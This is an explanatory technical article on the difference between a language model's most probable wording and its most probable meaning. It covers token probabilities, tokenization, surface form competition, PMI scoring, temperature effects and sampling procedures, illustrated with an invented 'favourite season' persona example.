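# The most probable wording and the most probable meaning of a language model's answer

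## Strings, meanings and two ways to pick the likeliest answer

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every reply it could give to a question. A separate rule then selects one reply. People who want to know "the model's answer" often ask for the most probable one, which can mean either the single wording with the highest probability or the meaning with the highest total probability across all the wordings that express it. These sometimes differ, in which case the most probable wording expresses an answer that the model gives less often than some other answer.

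### From tokens to the probability of a reply

Language models build text out of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A typical vocabulary has roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*). At each step, the model uses the prompt and the reply so far to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. A special token marks the end of the reply.

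The probability of a whole reply follows by multiplication. Let x stand for the prompt, and let s stand for a reply made of the tokens s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ, the last of which is the end token. Then:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | x, s₁) × … × P(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". If the token "Autumn" opens a reply with probability 0.27, a full stop follows it with probability 0.6, and the reply then ends with probability 0.99, then the complete reply "Autumn." has probability 0.27 × 0.6 × 0.99, or about 0.16. Every factor is at most one, so long replies have small probabilities even when each step is nearly certain. For example, a sequence of thirty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.04.

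Software samples a reply by drawing one token at random from the model's next-token distribution, appending it to the text, and repeating this with the model's new distribution until it draws the end token. Aboulalaâ shows that this procedure produces each whole reply with exactly the probability given by the product formula. A reply's frequency in a sample of replies therefore estimates its probability.

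Most systems have settings that adjust the distribution before the draw. The most common is temperature, a positive number T. The software raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 moves them to about 0.69 and 0.31, and a temperature of 2 moves them to about 0.55 and 0.45. A temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged. Another setting, top-p truncation, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p. Aboulalaâ reports a default temperature of 1.0 in the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while DeepSeek documents a temperature of 0.6 with p at 0.95. These settings change the distribution over replies, so a claim about the "most probable" reply is incomplete without them. The examples below assume temperature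 1 and no truncation.

### The likeliest token and the likeliest reply

Greedy decoding takes the most probable next token at every step, with no random draw, and the result is the greedy reply. This is not always the most probable reply overall. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives an example with a vocabulary of three letters and an end token. Greedy decoding selects A (probability 0.5), then B (0.4), then C (0.4), then the end token (0.6), for a product of 0.048. Choosing C as the second token instead, at only 0.3, raises the probability of the best third token from 0.4 to 0.6. The end token again has probability 0.6, so the product is 0.054.

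The modal string is the most probable complete reply when each different wording counts as a separate reply ("mode" is the statistical term for the most probable outcome). Finding it for certain is hard because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. Beam search, a common approximation, extends several partial replies at once and keeps the most probable ones at each step.

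The most probable string is not always a sensible answer. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of generation methods, cites 2019 work by Stahlberg and Byrne in which an exact search for the most probable string in machine translation often returned an empty translation. That result concerns older translation systems and may not carry over to current chat models.

Greedy decoding may do well enough on constrained tasks. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) tested OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini on a puzzle and found that the model's greedy answer was far more probable than a reference answer. The test compared only those two strings, so some third string could be more probable still.

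### One string, several token sequences

A string is a sequence of characters, and more than one sequence of tokens can spell it. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "Tokens" as an example. Llama 2's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, normally splits this word into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" spell it too. In all, 52 token sequences spell the word. Strictly, the probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that spell it. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to define a model's distribution over character strings.

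Geh and colleagues prove that summing the probabilities of all the ways to split a text into tokens is intractable in general, so practitioners usually take the probability of the tokenizer's own split and ignore the others. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, estimated that this shortcut changes the logarithm of a text's probability by no more than 0.5 per cent in most cases, with larger gaps for text full of long, complex words. Occasionally the most probable split differs from the tokenizer's own, although the reader sees the same word. For "tongueless", Geh and colleagues found that Google's Gemma model put 0.518 of the word's probability on the split "tongue" and "less", and 0.474 on the tokenizer's split. For short replies in everyday English, it is safe to treat a string and its standard token sequence as the same thing.

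Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, split this output into a reasoning trace and a final answer. The same answer can follow many traces, so its probability is again a sum, this time over all those traces. They argue against aiming for the likeliest complete transcript, because two derivations of the same answer then compete instead of having their probabilities added. In their tests on mathematics and programming problems, a method aimed at the summed probability of answers outperformed one that favours likely transcripts. The tests used models of up to 8 billion parameters and problems with checkable solutions, so they support summing for tasks of that kind. For questions of taste, which have no solution to check, the case for summing rests on what the person asking wants to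 know.

### From strings to meanings

The probabilities of paraphrases can be summed in the same way. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that a model with its probability divided between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is not uncertain about anything a user cares about. Pooling such replies requires an equivalence rule, which decides whether two replies to a question count as having the same meaning. Kuhn and colleagues require that every reply matches itself, that any match holds in both directions, and that if a first reply matches a second and the second matches a third, the first also matches the third. A rule with these properties sorts all possible replies into meaning classes that do not overlap. A practical test may not meet all three requirements.

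The probability of a meaning class c is the sum of the probabilities of its strings:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over all strings s in c

Each string belongs to exactly one class, so these totals add up to one. Together they form the meaning distribution. In an illustration by Kuhn and colleagues, the answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The meaning distribution is then 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London.

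"The most probable answer" can mean the most probable wording or the most probable meaning. Argmax means the item for which a quantity is largest.

Modal string: s* = argmax over strings s of P(s | x)

Modal meaning: c* = argmax over classes c of Σ P(s | x), summed over all strings s in c

The modal string is the single most probable wording. The modal meaning is the one with the highest total probability when the probabilities of all its wordings are added together. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) use the same construction in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* and call the most probable class the "semantic prediction". Both formulas give Paris in the Paris illustration, but they can give different answers when one meaning's probability is spread over many wordings. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) describe this spread in *Surface Form Competition* for pairs such as "computer"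 and "PC".

Each formula gives the best guess in a different guessing game. Suppose someone has to guess a model's randomly sampled reply before the model produces it. The best guess is the modal string if only a word-for-word match scores a point, and any member of the modal meaning if every reply with the same meaning scores. Aboulalaâ considers the word-for-word game a poor objective for text, because a reply that differs from the guess by one comma scores no better than a complete failure.

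### The season example

A persona is the character that a model presents in conversation, such as a named assistant with stated tastes and values. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a user's request fills one turn of a dialogue and the language model completes the turn of a character called the Assistant, so the user is in an important sense talking to this character and not to the AI itself. Theories differ on what such a character is, but its replies have probabilities whichever theory is correct.

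Suppose that someone asks a persona to name its favourite season. The numbers below are invented for illustration and come from no real model.

| Meaning class | Replies and their probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | "Autumn." 0.16; "I'd say autumn." 0.13; "Autumn, for the colours." 0.11; "Probably fall." 0.08 | 0.48 |
| Declines to choose | "I don't have a favourite season." 0.22; "As an AI, I have no preferences among seasons." 0.06 | 0.28 |
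| Spring | "Spring." 0.14; "I like spring best." 0.06 | 0.20 |
| All else | Various | 0.04 |

The most probable string is "I don't have a favourite season." at 0.22, compared with 0.16 for "Autumn." The most probable meaning is autumn at 0.48, compared with 0.28 for declining. The unlisted replies, which total 0.04, cannot change either result. Even if all of them counted as declining, that meaning would reach only 0.32.

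With these numbers, the greedy reply happens to be the modal string. If the tokenizer treats "I" as a single token, the three listed replies that begin with it have a total probability of 0.41, compared with 0.27 for the two that begin with "Autumn". Greedy decoding therefore starts with "I" and continues along the most likely of the three. But if the reply with probability 0.22 were worded "No favourite, really.", the most likely first token would be "Autumn". A full stop is more likely than a comma to come next, so the greedy reply would be "Autumn.", even though the modal string would still be a reply that names no favourite. The greedy reply thus depends on which replies share their first tokens, which has no necessary connection with what they mean.

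A company may want one canonical answer from a persona to use in the character's description, or to give every user the same reply. A researcher may want one in order to compare two versions of a model question by question. Ordinary sampling does not provide this. In the season example, two users who ask separately would receive replies with the same meaning only about 35 per cent of the time (0.48² + 0.28² + 0.20²). The character's description would depend on the formula, since a company using the modal string would write that the persona has no favourite season, while one using the modal meaning would write that it prefers autumn. Autumn is the most common meaning, but slightly more than half of all replies express something else. The replies may also not all come from the same character. Anthropic's *assistant axis* notes that personas can be unstable and raises the possibility that another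 character sometimes takes the Assistant's place.

### The procedure in order

Nobody can list every reply that a real model might produce, so in practice the most probable meaning has to be estimated from a sample. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) describes an early version of this idea, which is to sample several lines of reasoning and take a majority vote over their final answers. For free-form replies, the method also needs a rule for deciding which replies mean the same thing and a way to choose a wording for the winning meaning.

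1. Fix the exact prompt, including any instructions that define the persona, together with the model version and the sampling settings.
2. Write down the equivalence rule, preferably before reading any replies, so that the results do not influence it.
3. Draw a number of replies independently, each in a fresh conversation.
4. Sort the replies into meaning classes according to the rule.
5. Estimate the probability of each class by its share of the sample. If 47 replies out of 100 name autumn, the estimate for autumn is 0.47.
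6. Measure how concentrated the meaning distribution is. The usual measure is semantic entropy, which is low when one meaning dominates and high when several compete.
7. Take the class with the highest estimate and choose a representative reply, which is the actual string that will state the winning meaning.

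## When pooling paraphrases changes the winner

Sorting replies by meaning takes much more work than looking for the most probable string, and is only worthwhile if it can change the answer. In the season example, it changes the answer from a refusal to "autumn."

### The cost of many wordings

Let m(c) stand for the probability of the most probable string in meaning class c. The top share of the class is the fraction of its total probability that this one string holds:

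top share of c = m(c) / P(c | x)

In the season example, "Autumn." holds 0.16 of autumn's 0.48, a top share of one third. "I don't have a favourite season." holds 0.22 of 0.28, a top share of 0.79. The probability of the best string is the class total multiplied by the top share. Comparing meanings by their best strings therefore penalizes classes with small top shares, even though the top share depends only on how the model words an answer, not on how often it gives that answer.

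Logarithms turn the multiplication into a subtraction. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and losing one bit means halving the probability. The min-entropy of a distribution is minus the logarithm of its largest probability. For the wordings within one class, that largest probability is the top share, so:

log₂ m(c) = log₂ P(c | x) − H∞(c), where H∞(c) = −log₂ (top share of c)

H∞(c) measures the wording spread of the class, which is how widely its probability is divided among its wordings. It is zero for a class with only one wording. The figures for the season example follow, with small discrepancies from rounding.

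| Meaning class | log₂ of class total | Wording spread (bits) | log₂ of best string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | −1.06 | 1.58 | −2.64 |
| Declines to choose | −1.84 | 0.35 | −2.18 |
| Spring | −2.32 | 0.51 | −2.84 |

Autumn starts 0.78 bits ahead of declining but loses 1.24 bits more to wording spread, so its best string finishes 0.46 bits behind. In general, a more probable meaning a loses the comparison of best strings to a less probable meaning b exactly when its extra wording spread exceeds its lead:

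H∞(a) − H∞(b) > log₂ P(a | x) − log₂ P(b | x)

Only the most probable string in each class affects the result here. As long as "Autumn." keeps its 0.16, the result is the same whether the other 0.32 is spread over three wordings or three hundred.

A change of style can therefore look like a change of opinion. Suppose a developer trains the persona to answer more briefly, without changing how often it gives each answer, and half the probability on the longer autumn replies moves to "Autumn." That string now has a probability of 0.32, which makes it more probable than any refusal, even if a single sentence holds the whole 0.28 for declining. A researcher who compared the two versions by their most probable strings would wrongly conclude that the persona had acquired a favourite season.

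The effect grows with the length of the reply. Suppose a reply contains five places where the model chooses between wordings with the same meaning, the choices are independent, and the most probable wording has a probability of 0.7 each time. The most probable version of the whole reply then accounts for 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of that meaning's total probability. If a second meaning is expressed by a set phrase with a probability of 0.98 at each of five places, its most probable version accounts for about 90% of its total. The first meaning would need more than five times the total probability of the second for their most probable versions to be equally probable.

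Choosing the most probable wording favours proper names and stock phrases, which leave little room for variation. It also favours refusals if the model was trained to decline in a fixed form of words. Holtzman and colleagues observe that models often assign high probability to generic wrong answers such as "I don't know". They suggest that competition between wordings may explain why models produce bland text when they are uncertain, but leave this as a hypothesis for later work.

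A model is not necessarily wrong to give two paraphrases different probabilities. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) argues that paraphrases are rarely exact equivalents and carry different amounts of information. Even "I threw the box to John" and "I threw John the box" may differ slightly in meaning. In the season example, "Autumn, for the colours." includes a reason that "Autumn." lacks. Pooling is meant to ignore such differences, because the question was only about the season.

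### When no change is possible

If a single string has a probability above 0.5, pooling paraphrases cannot change the winner. The string's meaning class also has a total above 0.5, which leaves less than 0.5 for all the other classes together. A high total for a meaning does not guarantee that the most probable string expresses that meaning. For example, one meaning could have a total of 0.9 spread over eighteen wordings of 0.05 each, while another has its entire 0.1 on one sentence, making that sentence the most probable string.

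A more general condition applies when someone knows the probabilities of a few strings with different meanings but not the meanings of the rest. Pooling cannot change the winner if the remaining probability is smaller than the gap between the top two strings, because the leader would stay ahead even if all of it belonged to the runner-up. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* with a question about what to use for submerging oneself in water. If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 remains. Even if every remaining string were a synonym of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45.

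With only two known strings, this condition requires the leader's probability to exceed 0.5. A third known string lowers that threshold. If three strings with different meanings have probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.20, the remaining 0.10 can raise the runner-up to at most 0.35, so the leader wins with less than half of the total probability.

In the season example, the best strings of the three main classes have probabilities of 0.22, 0.16 and 0.14. This leaves 0.48 unassigned, which is more than the 0.06 gap between the top two, so pooling could change the winner. Sorting the listed replies by meaning leaves only 0.04 unassigned, too little to change the pooled winner. These conditions can rule out a change of winner, but failing them does not show that one occurs, since the runner-up may have no paraphrases.

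Pooling also leaves the winner unchanged if every class has the same top share. An instruction to reply with one word from a fixed list nearly meets this condition, because it permits only one wording for each meaning. But a persona told to name one of four seasons can no longer decline, so its answers may differ from those it gives when asked freely.

### The same problem in parsing and translation

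Researchers ran into this problem long before chat models, when working on parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence and represent it as a tree. Some parsers of the 1990s built trees from stored fragments, and different combinations of fragments (called derivations) could produce the same tree. The probability of a tree was the sum of the probabilities of its derivations. If one tree has a single derivation with a probability of 0.20 and another has three derivations with 0.12 each, the second tree is more probable, at 0.36, even though the first has the most probable derivation.

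Finding the best derivation was fast, but Khalil Sima'an proved in *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Disambiguation by Means of Tree-Grammars* (1996) that finding the most probable tree under such a grammar is NP-hard. No known algorithm can solve every case without its running time growing very quickly as sentences get longer.

Statistical translation systems had the same difficulty. They could produce the same translated sentence through different derivations, each cutting the original into phrases in its own way, and most systems judged a translation by its single best derivation. Li, Eisner and Khudanpur, in *Variational Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation* (2009), tried to account for all the derivations by approximating the system's full distribution with a simpler model, in which each word's probability depends only on the few words before it. They searched that model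 for the best translation and reported better translations than the usual method gave.

The formula for wording spread applies to these cases if derivations replace strings. Grouping was much easier because two derivations belong together if they produce exactly the same tree or sentence, which a computer can check without judging meaning. The obstacle was the amount of computation. For replies in ordinary language, someone also has to decide what counts as the same answer.

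### Surface form competition

Language model researchers have studied this problem with multiple-choice tests. They usually compute the probability of each option as a continuation of the question and take the most probable option as the model's choice. Holtzman and colleagues argued in 2021 that this method underestimates what models know because different strings for the same concept compete for probability. They called this competition "surface form competition."

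One of their examples is a question about submerging oneself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense. But a model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub" or "A bathtub", which are sensible answers but aren't among the options. "Whirlpool bath" gets little probability because the phrase is rare, so "Puddle" can win even though the model's most probable meaning is some kind of bath.

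The listed wording may not be the most probable string in its class, so the loss can exceed the min-entropy. In the researchers' example, which asks for the most populous nation in North America, OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 correctly chooses "USA" over "Canada". If "U.S. of A." replaces "USA" as an option, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability.

Their remedy is a score based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much the question raises the probability of an option:

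PMI score of option y = log P(y | question) − log P(y | neutral phrase)

For the dataset that contains the bath question, the neutral phrase is "? the answer is:". A rare wording has a low probability after both the question and the neutral phrase, so the subtraction removes much of the penalty for rarity.

The formula for class totals shows what this correction can achieve. The probability of an option is its class total multiplied by that option's share of the class. If the share is the same after the question as after the neutral phrase, it cancels and leaves:

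PMI score = log P(c | question) − log P(c | neutral phrase)

Wording spread no longer affects the score, but the score is still not the log-probability of the meaning, because the second term lowers it for meanings that are probable whatever the question is. Suppose that one meaning has a probability of 0.5 after the question and 0.25 after the neutral phrase, while another has 0.3 and 0.1. The first is the modal meaning, but the second has the higher PMI score, because the question tripled its probability and only doubled that of the first. Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly object that an answer that suits many questions receives an artificially low score. For a persona that declines many kinds of question, PMI could rank declining below another answer even where declining is the most frequent answer.

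The correction nonetheless did well in its first tests. Holtzman and colleagues compared it with other scoring rules on 16 test sets drawn from 13 datasets, using GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. PMI had the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on 62.5 to 86.7 per cent of the test sets, depending on the model. The gains varied widely, as these accuracies for the largest GPT-3 model show. The averaged score divides an option's log-probability by its number of tokens.

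| Dataset | Raw probability | Averaged by length | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Easy (simpler school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The researchers attribute the two failures to how the datasets were built. Many correct options in ARC Easy are stock answers, which raw probability favours. Many wrong options in HellaSwag are odd sentences that another program wrote, and their oddness is a clue that they are wrong. PMI discounts how plausible an option is on its own, so it removes that clue.

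Higher accuracy alone does not prove that competition between wordings caused the original errors. To test this, the researchers reversed the questions in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. In one original item, the options for continuing "The bar closed because" are "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the prompts are "It was crowded so" and "It was 3 AM so", and the score is the probability of "the bar closed" after each. The scored string is now the same for both options, so their wordings no longer compete. In the researchers' example, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability of the original option from about −16 to about −20, but the reversed score stayed at about −12.

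They concluded that competition was the main reason why raw probability did worse than PMI. The accuracies support this only partly. Reversing the questions improved raw scoring for four of the eight model sizes, left it unchanged for one and made it slightly worse for three, including the largest (from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent). All the scoring rules gave identical results on the reversed questions, but this was guaranteed because they differ only in how they adjust for the scored string. The example of the two times shows that competition exists, but it remains uncertain from the test as a whole what share of the errors competition caused.

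### A limit on how much competition can matter

Two years later, Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a way to measure competition directly instead of inferring it from accuracy. They define it as the total probability of all the synonyms of the listed options, leaving out the options themselves. Nobody can list every synonym, but the synonyms cannot have more probability than the options leave over. If PMA stands for the probability mass on the answer choices, meaning the sum of the probabilities of the listed options, then:

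0 ≤ surface form competition ≤ 1 − PMA

This upper limit and the gap between the top two options make up the no-change condition given above. A tester can use it to count the questions on which competition cannot have changed the model's choice.

The researchers applied it to six models and three datasets: OpenbookQA, CommonsenseQA and MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. Three of the models, including two versions of GPT-3, were trained only to predict the next token. The other three were trained further, mostly to follow instructions. The prompts contained up to eight solved examples and took one of three forms: the question alone, the question followed by the options in a sentence, or the question followed by lettered options, where the model only had to produce a letter.

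When the prompt gave lettered options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5 per cent of the choices of the three further-trained models on any of the datasets. When the prompt instead listed the options in a sentence, without letters, the researchers could rule out an effect on only 69 per cent of the MMLU questions for one of these models. When the prompt gave only the question, they could seldom rule it out for any model. Even for text-davinci-003, the strongest of the six, they could do so on just 7 per cent of the MMLU questions after two examples. An open question to a persona resembles the question-only form, so the result for lettered options does not carry over to it.

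Moving probability onto the listed options did not always improve the answers. The following figures are for CommonsenseQA with one solved example, where random guessing would give 20 per cent accuracy.

| Model | Question alone: PMA | Question alone: accuracy | Lettered options: PMA | Lettered options: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 1.6% | 57.4% | 97.3% | 18.4% |
| GPT-3 davinci | 4.6% | 63.5% | 98.5% | 48.3% |
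| FLAN-T5 XXL | 9.5% | 69.0% | 99.5% | 86.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | 13.6% | 71.4% | 99.9% | 79.4% |

OPT 30B and davinci were trained only on next-token prediction, and the lettered format made both less accurate. OPT 30B put nearly all its probability on the letters but chose among them no better than chance. The format made the two further-trained models more accurate, although FLAN-T5's training had included this dataset. A prompt can thus remove competition between wordings but also make it harder to tell which answer the model favours.

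PMI nearly always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the answer options, but it usually made the strongest models less accurate when the prompt showed them. For text-davinci-003 on MMLU, with lettered options and two examples, PMI lowered accuracy from 66.7 to 53.4 per cent. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore advised against using it with instruction-trained models when the prompt shows the options. All the models in these two studies are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often wording decides the winner in a current chat model.

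### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use PMI, mostly for models in training. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies it to CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA and the harder half of ARC, and corrects for length on several other datasets. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) relies on careful prompt design instead of correcting the probabilities.

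Which correction is used can matter as much as whether one is used at all. In *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), three scoring rules agreed on the model's chosen option only 58.0 per cent and 63.4 per cent of the time. The researchers used PMI as their main rule because they had chosen it in advance, not because it gave the best results. Choosing in advance guards against trying several rules and keeping the one that gives the most pleasing answer.

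Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared how well PMI, uncorrected scores and scores divided by the number of characters tracked a model's progress during training. When judged by how clearly the scores could be distinguished from random guessing, PMI won 66 per cent of its comparisons for models with 2 billion parameters, but only 17 per cent for three models with 7 billion or more. The researchers call the effect of size suggestive because they tested so few larger models. A rule can also track training well without finding the modal meaning, so the result bears more on PMI's usefulness in testing than on the theory behind it.

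In *Reversal Blessing*, a 2025 paper from Apple, Zhang, Bai and colleagues ran a larger version of the reversed COPA test with models they trained to predict text from right to left. Such a model can compute the probability of the question given each answer, so every option is again scored on the same string. This helped on four of the eleven tasks and hurt on the other seven, though it should have helped on nearly all of them if competition between answer wordings caused most errors. For one pair of 2-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose from 19.8 to 30.0 per cent on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, but fell from 60.9 to 45.9 per cent on HellaSwag. They conclude that competition and related scoring problems cannot explain the pattern alone. The right-to-left models were also slightly worse at predicting text in general, which may have affected the comparison.

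Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* For each answer option, they took up to five paraphrases, most of them written by another language model, and found the version to which the tested model gave the highest probability. Substituting this version for the correct answers only raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Easy by about 8 points, while doing so for the wrong answers only lowered it by about 12 points. Changes in these directions are expected, since choosing the best of several wordings gives one side an advantage, but their size shows that many of the model's choices were close enough for wording to decide them.

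They also trained English and Spanish models on the same material, using a translation, and scored every option by its best wording. For the smallest models on ARC Easy, this reduced the gap between the two languages from 2.3 points to 0.3. In an earlier comparison, PMI had reduced a gap of 5.3 points only to 4.4. The researchers found the same sensitivity to wording in open models with 70 and 120 billion parameters. However, using better wordings lowered the smallest English model's accuracy on HellaSwag from 44.4 to 41.3 per cent, which suggests that some of its earlier successes had depended on the wrong answers being badly worded.

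This method scores each option by its best wording instead of summing over all its wordings. An option is no longer penalized for an unlucky phrase such as "Whirlpool bath", but the score, an estimate of log₂ m(c), still penalizes options whose probability is spread over many wordings. Janeiro and colleagues chose the maximum because they wanted to find out whether a model had learned a fact in any form. Finding the answer a persona gives most often requires the sum. In the season example, scoring each meaning by its best wording would still select declining.

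*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) adds the probabilities of paraphrases. It uses a fixed map from phrases to a short list of possible states, such as "urgent" and "routine", with a separate category for irrelevant or ambiguous phrases. Pooling removes the effect of how the model words its answer, but the paper cautions that wording the same evidence differently in the prompt may still change the totals, which can change which meaning is most probable.

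## Drawing the sample and estimating how likely each meaning is

A tester first fixes the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings, because changing any of them can change the most probable meaning. The tester should also report all three with the result.

### The prompt and everything around it

For a chat model, the prompt x in P(s | x) includes the question, any earlier turns of the conversation, and the system prompt, which is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation, often to define the persona. If someone asks a persona for its favourite season twenty times in one conversation, the twenty replies come from twenty different distributions, because each answer becomes part of the prompt for the next. This is why the procedure uses a new conversation each time.

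Changes to a prompt that add no information can still affect the probabilities of a model's answers. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* gives an example in which one prompt gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, while an equivalent prompt gives them 0.20 and 0.40. The more probable phrase changes, but the total for their shared meaning stays at 0.60. Real totals are not always this stable. In the same paper's test of two small OpenAI models on 24 scenarios, the estimated probabilities stayed within a preset margin after the prompt was paraphrased in 93.8 per cent of cases for one model and in every case for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions of the possible answers lowered these figures to 70.8 and 81.3 per cent.

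Drawing more replies to the same prompt does not reveal this sensitivity. A tester who wants to know whether autumn leads across different wordings of the question can write several versions in advance, draw a separate sample for each and report the results side by side. The record should also include the date and model version, because a provider may change the model behind an interface.

### Temperature can change the winner

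Temperature is easiest to understand if it acts on complete replies. Raise the probability of every reply to a power α, then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

P_α(s | x) = P(s | x)^α / Σ P(s′ | x)^α, summed over all strings s′

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this the power distribution. At power 2 in the season example, the four autumn replies contribute 0.16² + 0.13² + 0.11² + 0.08², or 0.061, and the two refusals contribute 0.22² + 0.06², or 0.052, so autumn still leads. At power 3, the totals are 0.0081 for autumn and 0.0109 for declining, so declining leads. The lead changes just below a power of 2.4. As the power rises further, the modal string takes a growing share of the probability, until the modal meaning is whatever that string expresses. Sharpening therefore penalizes meanings that are spread across many wordings, which pooling was meant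 to prevent.

Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found a similar effect on reasoning problems. They compared majority votes over eight ordinary samples with votes over samples sharpened to power 4, across three models and three problem sets. Sharpening lowered the score in seven of the nine combinations, by up to 18.5 percentage points. They attribute this to problems where several moderately probable lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer but the single most probable line leads to a wrong one. Sharpening before the vote can then make the wrong answer win. They also found that the same power affected some problems much more than others, because its effect depends on how widely the log-probabilities of the replies vary. A fixed power would likewise distort some items of a personality questionnaire more than others.

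Real systems apply temperature to each token instead, which gives a different distribution. At a temperature of 0.5, the first token "I" in the season example has a weight of (0.13 + 0.22 + 0.06)², or 0.168, regardless of how the probability is divided among the replies that begin with it. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete reply before adding, so those replies have a total weight of only 0.13² + 0.22² + 0.06², or 0.069.

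The table compares the two methods. It leaves out the unlisted replies after the first row and treats the wording of each listed reply as certain once it diverges from the others.

| Setting | Autumn | Declines to choose | Spring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Power 2 on whole replies | 0.448 | 0.382 | 0.170 |
| Temperature 1/2 on each token | 0.445 | 0.450 | 0.105 |
| Power 3 on whole replies | 0.370 | 0.495 | 0.135 |
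| Temperature 1/3 on each token | 0.345 | 0.613 | 0.042 |

A per-token temperature of 0.5 already puts declining narrowly ahead. Like the greedy reply, this result depends on the opening words. If the main refusal were worded "No favourite, really.", the same temperature would give autumn a probability of 0.58 and declining 0.28, while the power distribution would stay the same.

Rescaling to get the power distribution requires a sum over every possible reply, so users can't select it as a setting and programs can only approximate it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) reports that existing methods fail to do so accurately with realistic amounts of computation. Most testers will therefore be using per-token temperature.

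Truncation can remove a meaning altogether. In the season example, top-p truncation at 0.6 keeps only "I" and "Autumn" as first tokens, and after "I" it drops the continuation that leads to "I like spring best." The persona would then never name spring, although it does so in 20 per cent of untruncated replies.

The most probable meaning can change with the sampling settings, so the settings should suit the purpose. A company that wants to know what its users will read should sample with the settings its product uses, while a researcher studying the model's own distribution should use temperature 1 without truncation.

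### Counting replies or adding up wordings

The simplest estimate of a meaning's probability is its share of the sampled replies. For a fixed class, this share is correct on average, and calculating it requires only the text of the replies. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used this method on five commercial models, whose interfaces often hide token probabilities, in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They note that the share measures agreement, not correctness, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

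Counting replies by meaning works even when no two replies have the same wording. Ahmed and Singh (2026), in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*, give the example of a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The most probable sequence of 20 flips is all heads, but its probability is only about 0.08 per cent, while sequences with 13, 14 or 15 heads have a total probability of over 53 per cent. Similarly, a sample of long replies will almost never contain the most probable string, but it can still give a good estimate of how often each meaning occurs.

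If the interface provides token probabilities, a tester can instead list wordings in advance, compute their exact probabilities with the product formula, and add these up by class. This removes sampling error but misses every wording not on the list. The total probability of the missing wordings is the unexpressed mass. Suppose the list for the season question contains "Autumn.", "I'd say autumn.", "I don't have a favourite season." and "Spring." Autumn has 0.29, declining has 0.22 and spring has 0.14, which leaves 0.35 unexpressed. Autumn's lead of 0.07 is smaller than the unexpressed mass, so the tester can't tell from this list which meaning is most probable. A list of all eight replies would be enough to tell.

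Dividing the listed totals by their sum hides how much probability the list leaves out and can magnify errors. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty* gives a bound of 2e/m on the sum of the errors in the rescaled shares, where e is the total error from wordings in the wrong class, omitted wordings and miscalculated probabilities, and m is the smallest total probability that the declared meanings could have. If e is 0.03, the bound is 0.075 when m is 0.80 and 0.30 when m is 0.20.

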